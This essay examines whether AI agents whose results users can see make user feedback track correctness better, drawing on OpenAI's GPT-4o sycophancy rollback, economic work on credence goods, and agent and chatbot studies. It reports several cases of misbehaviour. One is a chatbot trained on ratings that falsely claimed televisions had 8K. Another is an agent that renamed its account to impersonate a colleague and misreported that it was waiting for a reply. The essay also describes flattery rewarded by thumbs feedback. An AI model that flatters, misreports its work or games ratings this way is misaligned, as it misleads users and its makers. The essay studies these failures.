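# Whether AI agents with visible results make user feedback more sensitive to correctness

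## What would make user feedback sensitive to correctness?

User feedback is anything a product's users do that helps its maker judge how well the product worked. For an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, it includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, complaints, corrections, and whether users keep the assistant's work or continue paying for the service. Companies rely on this feedback because it comes from real requests. But people often ask an assistant questions they can't answer themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge the response. Their feedback may therefore depend only weakly on whether the AI's work was correct. That could change when the AI carries out a task whose result the user can see, instead of answering in text.

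### What makers do with feedback

The most direct use of user feedback is in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, tunes it on examples of good responses, and then has it write answers to many prompts. Each answer is scored using several reward signals, which are numbers computed from the answer or from people's reactions to it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The things OpenAI tries to score include correctness and whether users like the answer.

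Feedback also helps companies decide which version of a model to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a candidate version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, who stay on the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Return rates can conflict with answer quality. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower, more capable one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company trained the router on users' switches between models, preference rates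 and measured correctness. Four months after introducing the router, OpenAI removed it for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because the slower models can take minutes. Those models also cost OpenAI more to run, so usage may not be the only reason for the rollback. Still, the source's explanation is plausible, because a user notices a two-minute wait at once but may never discover the error that the wait would have prevented.

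Ratings are explicit feedback, in which the user gives a verdict the maker asked for. Implicit feedback is what the maker infers from behaviour that had some other purpose, such as keeping the answer, correcting it, or cancelling the subscription. Explicit feedback is scarce, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for a substitute. They recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 paid crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. With these signals added, a model that predicts which answers people prefer went from 55% accuracy to 64%. However, the model was predicting preference, which may or may not follow correctness.

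Users' messages in the conversation itself are a more plentiful kind of implicit feedback, but they are hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative. Some users told the model it had made a mistake, but others reworded their request or asked for something the first answer lacked, such as an axis label on a plot, and these messages can follow an answer with no error. Praise was also an unreliable sign of correctness. In one of the two collections they studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and the user was encouraging it. The feedback was also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, caught only about 36% of the messages that the human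 labellers had marked.

### The correctness gap

Correctness-sensitive feedback is feedback that is clearly more negative when the work is wrong than when it is right. To put a number on it, take the share of wrong results that draw a negative reaction and subtract the share of right results that draw one:

gap = P(negative reaction | wrong result) − P(negative reaction | right result)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose users complain about 30 of every 100 wrong answers and 10 of every 100 right ones. The gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A gap of 1 would mean that users complain about every wrong answer and no right ones. A gap of 0 would mean that they complain equally often about both, and a negative gap would mean that they complain more often about right answers.

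Users may complain about a correct answer because they disliked its tone, wanted a table, or held a false belief that it contradicted.

The size of the gap matters most when a company trains on the reactions. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if nobody complains and 0 otherwise. In the example, right answers average 0.90 and wrong ones 0.70, so the gap, 0.20, is the extra reward for being right. If a flattering tone would prevent 25 of the 30 complaints about wrong answers, a flattering wrong answer would average 0.95, more than a plain right one. A model that was both flattering and right would score higher still, but if flattery is easier to learn than correctness, training will mostly produce flattery.

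None of this shows up in an average rating. Here are three invented products, each of which gives the right answer 90% of the time:

| Product | Complaints per 100 wrong answers | Complaints per 100 right answers | Gap | Answers without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 88% |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 88% |
| C | 3 | 13 | −0.10 | 88% |

The last column is the same because the overall complaint rate equals the complaint rate on right answers plus the gap times the share of answers that are wrong. For product A, that is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.12. The maker sees only the overall rate. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, product A's complaint rate would rise only from 12% to 20%, while product B's would not change.

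Individual complaints are weak evidence too. In product A, one in four answers that draw a complaint is wrong, compared with one in ten answers overall, and users don't complain about 70% of wrong answers. Measuring the gap requires determining which results were wrong without asking the users, then comparing that with what the users did.

The gap can be negative in practice, meaning that people react negatively to right answers more often than to wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. If disagreement counts as the negative reaction, the gap is −0.11. The researchers attributed this result to their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. The figure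 therefore applies to questions where the wrong answer looks more plausible than the right one and is not an estimate for everyday use.

A good rating also does not mean that the user believed the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) treats satisfaction and perceived accuracy as separate judgments, because people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, and failing to notice that the answers were made up could not fully explain this. It suggests that a user may realise that an answer such as "State College" could be wrong and still prefer a concrete answer to none.

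Approval and accuracy can also diverge between whole assistants. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, several sets of standing instructions. On a test in which follow-up messages kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. These policy questions have no answer key, so the experiment cannot establish that people prefer errors, and the accuracy-first version may have lost points for its manner. Still, a company choosing between the two on satisfaction would have picked the one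 that gave in to pressure more often.

### The GPT-4o update of spring 2025

OpenAI made a choice of roughly this kind in public. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On April 28 it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them regardless of the merits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

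OpenAI published two explanations within days. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the company teaches its models partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, longer post, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal computed from thumbs data. It defended the signal in general because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic.

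OpenAI's defence of the thumbs-down can be true while the gap stays small. Even if a thumbs-down nearly always marks a real fault, most wrong answers may never get one, particularly if they are pleasant to read. Neither post gives figures showing how often that happens.

OpenAI's other checks on user opinion agreed with the thumbs ratings. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite four employees. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it launched the update because users approved of it. User feedback also led to the update's reversal, when users complained loudly after the release. Those complaints were about flattery, which anyone can recognize by reading a response, and the person with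 the cereal cafe knew the right answer before asking. Readers can't spot a false date or a bad dosage just by reading the response.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let problems with model behaviour block a launch. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps when users discover errors later, but not when they never discover them.

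### What an agent does and what its user sees

A chat assistant only replies in text, while an AI agent also uses tools to complete a task, for example by editing files, running commands or using accounts. An ordinary program gives the language model a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request based on that result. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. A run is everything from the user's instruction to that message.

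Suppose the owner of a small firm notices that its invoices show the wrong due date and types one sentence about it to a coding agent, which works on software inside a developer's project. The agent searches the project for the due-date calculation, opens four files, edits one, and runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code produces the right output. Two tests fail. The agent edits the file again and reruns the tests, and all of them pass. It then writes a paragraph saying it has fixed the problem. Larger tasks can take hundreds of such steps.

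When the agent finishes, the owner can look at the changed files, the test results and the agent's written report. The changed files are the work itself, but judging them takes time and some knowledge of programming. The test results come from running the code, which is more than a chat answer can offer, but a test checks only what its author thought to check, and the agent may have written or altered some of the tests itself. The report is the agent's own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. Like a chat answer, it is fluent text, and it provides no evidence that the work is right.

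Agents can produce observable outcomes, which are results the user can check without trusting the agent's account of them. For example, a user can open an invoice and look at the date, or check whether a refund promised by a customer-service agent has reached their bank account. Agents also give users more ways to react. Users can undo the changes or reply with pushback, a message that corrects or rejects what the agent just did. In a shared software project, the work may arrive as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers merge or reject. Some agent makers train on such reactions as they come in, and some charge only for delivered results.

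People disagree about whether agents widen or shrink the correctness gap. Some argue that visible results widen it, because users need no expertise to notice a program that crashes or a refund that never comes. Users should therefore complain about a larger share of wrong work than they do in chat. Others argue that long runs shrink the gap, because the mistake is in a step the user never reads, while the finished work looks complete and the agent's self-report is confident. Users should then complain about a smaller share of wrong work.

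## Why might agents expose errors better than chat answers, and why might they hide them?

A mistake must pass through four stages to become useful feedback. It must leave a trace that the user can see. The user must look at that trace. The user must then recognise the mistake and blame the agent for it. Finally, the maker's systems must record the user's reaction.

Suppose the agent that repaired the firm's invoices got the due date right for most customers but wrong for the few who have 60 days to pay. The error is visible on those customers' invoices, but the owner may never open one. If she does, she may not remember that the customer has 60 days. If she spots the error, she may correct the invoice by hand and say nothing, so the maker's records show a task that ended without a complaint.

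Multiplying the chances at the four stages gives the share of mistakes that lead to a recorded complaint. Suppose 90% of mistakes in chat answers leave a visible trace, users look at 60% of the traces, they recognise 70% of the mistakes they look at, and the maker records 80% of their reactions. Then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30, or 30 complaints per 100 wrong answers, the same as for product A in the earlier table. If every mistake an agent made left a trace and the other rates stayed the same, the figure would rise to 34. But if users also looked at only 50% of the agent's traces, it would fall to 28, lower than for chat.

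### What the user can judge, and when

The argument that agents expose errors fits an old distinction in economics, which sorts goods by when the buyer can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the version Nelson introduced in 1970. A buyer can inspect search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before paying, but can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repair is a standard example, because a driver whose car starts again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

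Many chat answers are credence goods, meaning that users can't easily judge their quality even after using them. A landlord who asks how much notice a tenant must get can follow the answer for years without learning whether it was right. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) also compares paid language-model services to credence goods, and argues that providers have a significant incentive to exploit what their customers cannot verify.

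An agent moves some of this work towards the experience class. A chat assistant asked why a program crashes gives an explanation, while an agent asked to fix the crash gives the user a program to run. If the program still crashes, the user can see that without knowing how to program, and without setting time aside to check, because they were going to use the program anyway. They are also likely to give implicit feedback that the maker can record, for instance by undoing the change. Nelson argues that buyers' main control over experience qualities is whether they buy again. If so, renewals should be better evidence of correctness for a coding agent than for an assistant that gives legal advice.

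The move is only partial, though, because an agent's bug fix is still a credence good under one of the two definitions that Dulleck et al. separate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Under the first, buyers cannot easily judge quality even after purchase, as with tuna that may or may not be dolphin-safe. Under the second, buyers don't know what they need but do observe the benefit of what they get. The landlord's answer fits the first definition, and the bug fix, like the car repair, fits the second.

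*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists several ways a car mechanic's customer can lose out: undertreatment, where the repair is too small to solve the problem; overtreatment, where the mechanic does more than the car needed; and overcharging, where the customer pays for work that nobody did. A visible result exposes undertreatment, because the car still won't start, but it doesn't expose the other two. Likewise, if an agent rewrites twelve files to fix a bug that needed one changed line, the owner sees only that the bug is gone. Any of the unnecessary changes may contain a new mistake.

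Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask your mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows cars can also check whether it was worn out. A coding agent's list of changed lines serves the same purpose, as does test output taken directly from the testing program, and neither depends on the agent's account of its work. But both are much more useful to a developer than to the owner of a small firm, so agents will probably expose errors best to the people who were already best at judging chat answers.

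The argument that agents expose errors better than chat answers is strongest when the agent produces something the user will put to use. A chat assistant that writes a spreadsheet formula also provides an experience good, since the user can paste the formula in and see it fail. An agent may spend an hour browsing the web before writing a market report, but the user still receives text whose claims are hard to check.

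### How a run can bury a mistake

Agents might hide errors partly because they produce more material to check. A user can usually read a whole chat answer, but few people will read a log of several hundred actions.

An agent's log often contains evidence of its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each log and marked where the mistake entered and where it surfaced. In 72% of the runs, the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, nearly all from question-answering tasks, so these figures don't show how often agents fail or how often users miss the evidence. They do suggest that a log can contain plenty of evidence of an error that goes unused.

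Other mistakes fall outside the result that the user asked for. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Any user would have noticed that no server was running, but checking the server would not have revealed the renamed account, which the agent never changed back. A chat assistant can give bad advice, but it cannot cause this kind of damage by itself.

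Users usually rely on the agent's own report to learn what it did. Nelson's discussion of advertising explains why this is a problem. The maker of a stomach remedy has an incentive to call it the most soothing one even if it is the least soothing, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. A report that a task is complete is similarly uninformative if the agent would have written it either way. Training on user reactions could reward reassuring reports just as it can reward flattery.

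*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believed an agent's log even though the visible result contradicted it. In the study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser while the user watches or does something else. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. The participant could have seen this on the restaurant's page without relying on the agent.

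Several participants said they would want to leave such an agent running and review its work later. They also found the logs long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point it was "hard for me to go back". So the convenience that makes agents attractive also makes users less likely to check their work.

People can also miss errors when they do look at an agent's work. In a second study with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants three different summaries of finished runs and asked whether the agent's answer was right. Participants caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A chat answer can also sound reasonable, but an agent can support its answer with a long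 record of sensible-looking work.

The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new interface, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than they were without the interface. Studies this small give only rough estimates. They also mostly used questions with no result to try out, where agents have the least advantage in exposing errors.

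The delay between a mistake and its symptoms makes it harder to blame the agent. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between a mistake and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. The delay can be much longer for the user. Suppose the invoice agent's change also altered the date when the firm emails payment reminders. Three weeks later, a customer complains about an early reminder, and the owner blames her email service.

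Even people with the complete log can struggle to say what went wrong. In 88 of the runs, human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of these, Claude traced the origin of the failure to an earlier step. The two labels answer slightly different questions, so this isn't simply disagreement, but it shows that a failure may reasonably be blamed on more than one step. A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgment, showed that a content filter belonging to the model's provider had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels for most of these runs blamed an agent other than the lead.

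At the last stage, a complaint has to reach the maker in a usable form. A complaint made three weeks later may go to the firm's own support desk, or appear in a new conversation with nothing linking it to the run that caused the problem. Either way, the maker's data shows a successful run with no complaint attached.

### A run of fifty steps

Both arguments can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent has an independent 2% chance of making an error at each step, and users can see 80% of errors in the finished work. Suppose also that users notice every visible error and never complain about correct work.

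On a one-step task, 2% of results are wrong and users catch 80% of those, so only 0.4% of the results that look correct contain an error.

In a 50-step task, the chance that the agent makes no error is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, so 63.6% of runs are faulty. The chance of a visible error at any one step is 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%, so the chance that a run contains no visible error is 0.984⁵⁰, or 44.6%. The other 55.4% of runs contain at least one. The share of faulty runs that contain a visible error is therefore 55.4 / 63.6, or 87%.

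While 44.6% of all runs look clean, only 36.4% are clean. The remaining 8.2% of all runs contain an error that the user cannot see. This means about 18% of the runs that look clean (8.2/44.6) contain a hidden error, compared with 0.4% on the one-step task.

Longer tasks therefore strengthen both effects. With more steps, a faulty run has more chances to show at least one visible error, and the correctness gap rises from 0.80 to 0.87. But the absence of a complaint also becomes much weaker evidence that the work is right, which the gap does not reflect. If a maker rewarded every run without a complaint during training, 18 of every 100 rewarded runs would be wrong. At 100 steps, the gap would rise to 0.92, and 33% of clean-looking runs would contain a hidden error.

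Hidden errors increase because longer runs fail far more often, even though length makes a faulty run easier to spot. If a one-step task failed as often as the 50-step run, 63.6% of the time, 26% of its clean-looking results would contain an error. Because a user gives only one verdict on 50 steps of work, feedback on long tasks may also be rarer, even where it is clearer.

### Changing the assumptions

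The example is deliberately simple. This table shows how its two main figures change when one assumption changes at a time. In each 50-step case, the agent starts with an average error rate of 2% per step.

| Invented case | Faulty runs in which the user notices an error | Runs with no noticed error that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 80% | 0.4% |
| 50 steps, as above | 87% | 18% |
| Errors occur only in the harder half of tasks, at 4% per step | 92% | 6% |
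| In each run, the user can see either all errors (80% of runs) or none (20%) | 80% | 26% |
| The agent fixes half of the visible errors before it finishes | 73% | 18% |
| The user must read a step to see its error, and reads 5 of the 50 | 12% | 61% |

The constant error rate has some support. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, a research organisation, on how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. A constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted the data reasonably well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

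Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had allowed the failure rate to change over the course of a task and concluded that it falls. Zhao (2026) then argued in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easier ones, so the failure rate will appear to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

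Zhao addressed this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. The comparison gave no evidence that the error rate falls, and for five leading models in an older release of METR's data it gave some evidence that the rate does not fall. That result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer release it varies with how METR obtained the human times. The dispute matters for predicting success on very long tasks but has little effect on this example. If the error rate fell steadily from 3% at the first step to 1% at the last, both figures would barely change.

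Differences between tasks have a larger effect. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run succeeded or every run failed. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent. Failures therefore seem to cluster in certain tasks. If errors do too, a faulty run will tend to contain several errors and users will be more likely to see one, as in the table's third row.

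Clustering in which errors the user can see has the opposite effect. The 87% figure holds only if each error independently has an 80% chance of being visible. But if the owner of the firm doesn't know the tax rules, she will miss every tax error in the run, however many there are. In the extreme case, where users can see either all of a run's errors or none, a longer run doesn't make errors any more likely to be exposed.

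Ord's model also assumes that one failed part makes the whole task fail, but coding agents often run tests and fix the errors they find. Tests are likely to catch errors that users would also have noticed, such as crashes. If the agent fixes half of those errors, the share of faulty runs falls from 64% to 45%. But the correctness gap narrows, and a run that looks clean is still about as likely to contain an error as before. User complaints can therefore become less informative to the agent's maker as the agent improves.

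The example also assumed attentive users, and changing this assumption weakens the exposure argument most. If users have to find errors by reading the steps, and they read only five, they will notice an error in about one faulty run in eight. Defenders of the argument can reply that users don't need to read the steps to see that a program crashes. The two sides disagree about how many of an agent's errors reach a result that people use, and how many stay in the log or in some side effect.

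The remaining assumption concerns what users do after noticing an error. In the basic example, 18% of the runs with a visible error also contain one that the user can't see. This doesn't affect the rating, since one visible error is enough for a complaint, but it matters a great deal for repairing the work. An owner who sees a wrong date on an invoice and asks for a full review may find that the reminder emails are wrong too. If she only asks the agent to correct the date, and it does, she may be satisfied with a run that is still faulty.

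## Do people judge AI work more accurately once they see its results?

The calculations so far used invented rates for how often people notice an agent's errors. Experiments can show how people behave on particular tasks by varying how much of the result they see before judging it. The clearest experiment compares the same people's ratings before and after they learned the outcome.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

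*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping chatbot. The study isolates the effect of seeing the outcome, which an agent might make possible, although this chatbot only replies in text and isn't an agent. A shopper has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot can see the table of prices and features, so the shopper has to ask about them. Each decision gets a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a product that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

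A shopper who rates the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy can only go by the result they expect, which depends on what the chatbot told them. Suppose a purchase scores 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. None of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does, and the shopper is 95% sure this is true. The shopper then expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 from buying it. With an honest answer, the shopper would have bought nothing and scored 0. If shoppers rate by expected benefit, they rate the false answer higher, and training on their ratings rewards it. Once the television arrives, the false answer turns out to be worth −1, which is less than the honest answer's 0.

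In Liang and colleagues' more general account, both kinds of rating average the same utility over the possible states of the world. An immediate rating takes the probabilities of those states from the user's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot has influenced, while a rating in hindsight takes them from the outcome. An AI model can simulate the outcome, as long as that model never sees what the chatbot told the user. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its score by influencing it.

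The researchers tested this by training two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, made the decision, and said which of two conversations it preferred. In one version it judged immediately after deciding, and in the other it saw a simulated outcome before judging. With immediate judgments, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, so the simulated shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate judgments claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the other model said that no option had it. Satisfaction and utility also diverged under immediate judgments when the chatbot recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

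The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios with one of the two trained chatbots. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price, and they rated the chatbot after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to calculate the regret rate.

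| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings collected at the end of the conversation (first row) were nearly equal for the two chatbots, with the worse one very slightly ahead. They gave almost no hint of the differences in the other three rows. These immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate judgments (p = 0.47). This suggests that training on feedback can make that feedback less informative, because the model learns to earn good ratings whether or not its advice is good.

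The result is best read as an upper estimate of how much an observable outcome helps, because the experiment made hindsight easier than it usually is. The researchers told buyers whether the product met the requirement, so nobody had to find or recognise the fault. This took care of the first three of the four stages that a mistake must pass through. People who bought nothing received no new information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly steered away from a suitable product still had no reason to complain. The researchers also generated the replies in advance with the trained models and tested people only on shopping.

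### Programs that people can run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recorded people testing AI-written programs on a public website. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models each write a program, and the site runs both programs side by side. The visitor can click buttons, type into forms and edit the code before voting for one program, a tie, or "both bad". The site shows neither program until both models have finished, because people may favour the faster model even if its work is worse. Users' impatience may also have affected ChatGPT's router.

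The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues ranked models using the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code ran. They argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably, and they cite earlier research in which people who only read code often misjudged whether it was correct. They can't test this claim with these votes, because the filter left no group that voted on the code alone.

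The closest evidence comes from AI judges. The researchers asked 15 language models to predict whether people had voted for one program, the other, or a tie. The models first saw only the conversation and code, then also the screenshots and logs that the programs produced. Thirteen of the 15 became more accurate with the added results, and GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two models from one family became much worse, which the researchers attribute to instability in handling images alongside text. So something visible in the running programs influenced people's votes, and the models couldn't easily work it out from the code. It might have been correctness, such as a working button, or just appearance, such as a nicer colour scheme.

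The voters seem to have chosen carefully. Two programmers with more than five years' experience reran the programs from 470 of these conversations without seeing the original votes, and agreed with those votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the site's voters. But the experts were also stating which program they preferred, and people can agree on that for reasons unrelated to correctness.

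Appearance still mattered to some voters. In one conversation, a user asked for an event-planning app, then picked a date, typed in a time and a placeholder name, and checked that the form accepted them. The user then called the interface boring and asked for more emojis, graphics and exciting colours. This request doesn't mean that the user ignored faults, but a vote at the end of the conversation would cover both function and appearance. Voters could mark correctness and interface design separately, but the ranking uses the overall vote, so it can't show how much each contributed.

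Running a program may even give appearance more influence, because users can't see its colours or layout until it runs. The researchers' example is a photo gallery written by two models. Both versions look reasonable as code, but when they run, one is a working, attractive grid and the other falls short. Anyone would choose the first, but because it both works better and looks better, the choice doesn't show which quality mattered. Votes are harder to interpret when the correct program looks worse than the incorrect one.

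Most tests were also short. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users clicked and typed in a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In 30 seconds, a user can find a button that does nothing, but can rarely find a mistake that appears only with unusual input.

An older experiment involved a mistake of that kind. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 participants, mostly students, short pieces of AI-written Python. Programming assistants at the time mainly suggested code for people to insert. Eight participants used an editor that continuously displayed the values inside the program as it ran, and the other nine had a button that ran the program and printed its output. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically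 first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions for this task was correct.

Three of the nine people without the live display accepted a faulty suggestion. One never ran it. The other two ran it on the provided example but didn't notice that two pairs had tied, so the answer looked fine. One of these two had trusted a code comment that ties were resolved alphabetically. Nobody with the live display accepted a faulty suggestion, and five of the eight spotted the tie by looking at the intermediate values. In a second task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. All six failures occurred without the display, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.206 on each task).

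Even so, the two people who ran the faulty code saw its result and still misjudged it. The result was a pair of letters, and they could not easily tell it was the wrong pair. The people who caught the error mostly did so by looking at how the program reached its answer, which is the part of the work an agent's user is least likely to read.

### What users value at delivery

Coding agents change who writes the code as well as what users see. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how the change in who writes the code affects people's understanding of their own programs. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two assistants, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, let the student accept or reject the edits, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's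 code and helped only with syntax, in generic snippets of at most five lines, so students using it had to write most of the program themselves. An ordinary chat assistant would have been much more useful, because it would have written the whole program on request. The study therefore in effect compares delegating the code with writing it.

The students had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Students could preview their game as they worked. An AI grader scored each submission against 15 hidden rules. On a sample of 20 submissions, its scores almost perfectly matched a researcher's.

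The students then did two more tasks that they had not been told about. First, they answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look back at it. Some were about which pieces of code it contained, and others were about what a piece was for or what would happen if it changed. Then they had 20 minutes to add three things to the game: a win for taking all four corners, a different colour for each player's symbols, and a button to reset the board. Everyone used the limited chatbot for these additions.

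Agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, although the two groups had done similarly well on a skills quiz at the start. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they scored only a little higher on average, and they scored lower once the researchers statistically accounted for how accurate the first version had been. The most likely explanation is that agent users started the extension with better code but understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

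The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those with better quiz scores built more accurate games. Among agent users, novices' games were as accurate as those of stronger students, but the novices understood their code less well. A good first result is therefore weak evidence that the user could spot a problem in it.

Students found the agent more helpful and less effortful than the chatbot, and they preferred it even though they recognised that it left them with a weaker understanding. Even students who had used only the chatbot in the study gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 to preferring the agent for new tasks, compared with 2.7 to preferring the chatbot and 4.1 to being able to switch between the two.

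The agent's games met more of the requirements, so the students' preference matched correctness at the moment of delivery. The difficulty came later, when they had to explain or change the code. If the agent's maker had asked for ratings when the game was finished, the praise would have been deserved for the game as delivered, but it would not have reflected that difficulty. It would also have missed any hidden error that surfaced while the students were extending the game. This is similar to what happened with the shopping chatbot, except that the shoppers were wrong about what they had bought, while these students knew what they were giving up.

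The students' comments also suggest that a visible result can replace checking. Some said that because they could preview the website, they felt no desire to review the agent's changes. One rarely reviewed them despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Relying on the preview is efficient if it shows everything that matters, but here it did not. One requirement was that the game's style file should centre the page, and the preview could not show whether the centring was done in that file. Another student complained that the agent sometimes changed unexpected parts of the program or broke functions that had worked, and a user would notice a broken function only by trying it again.

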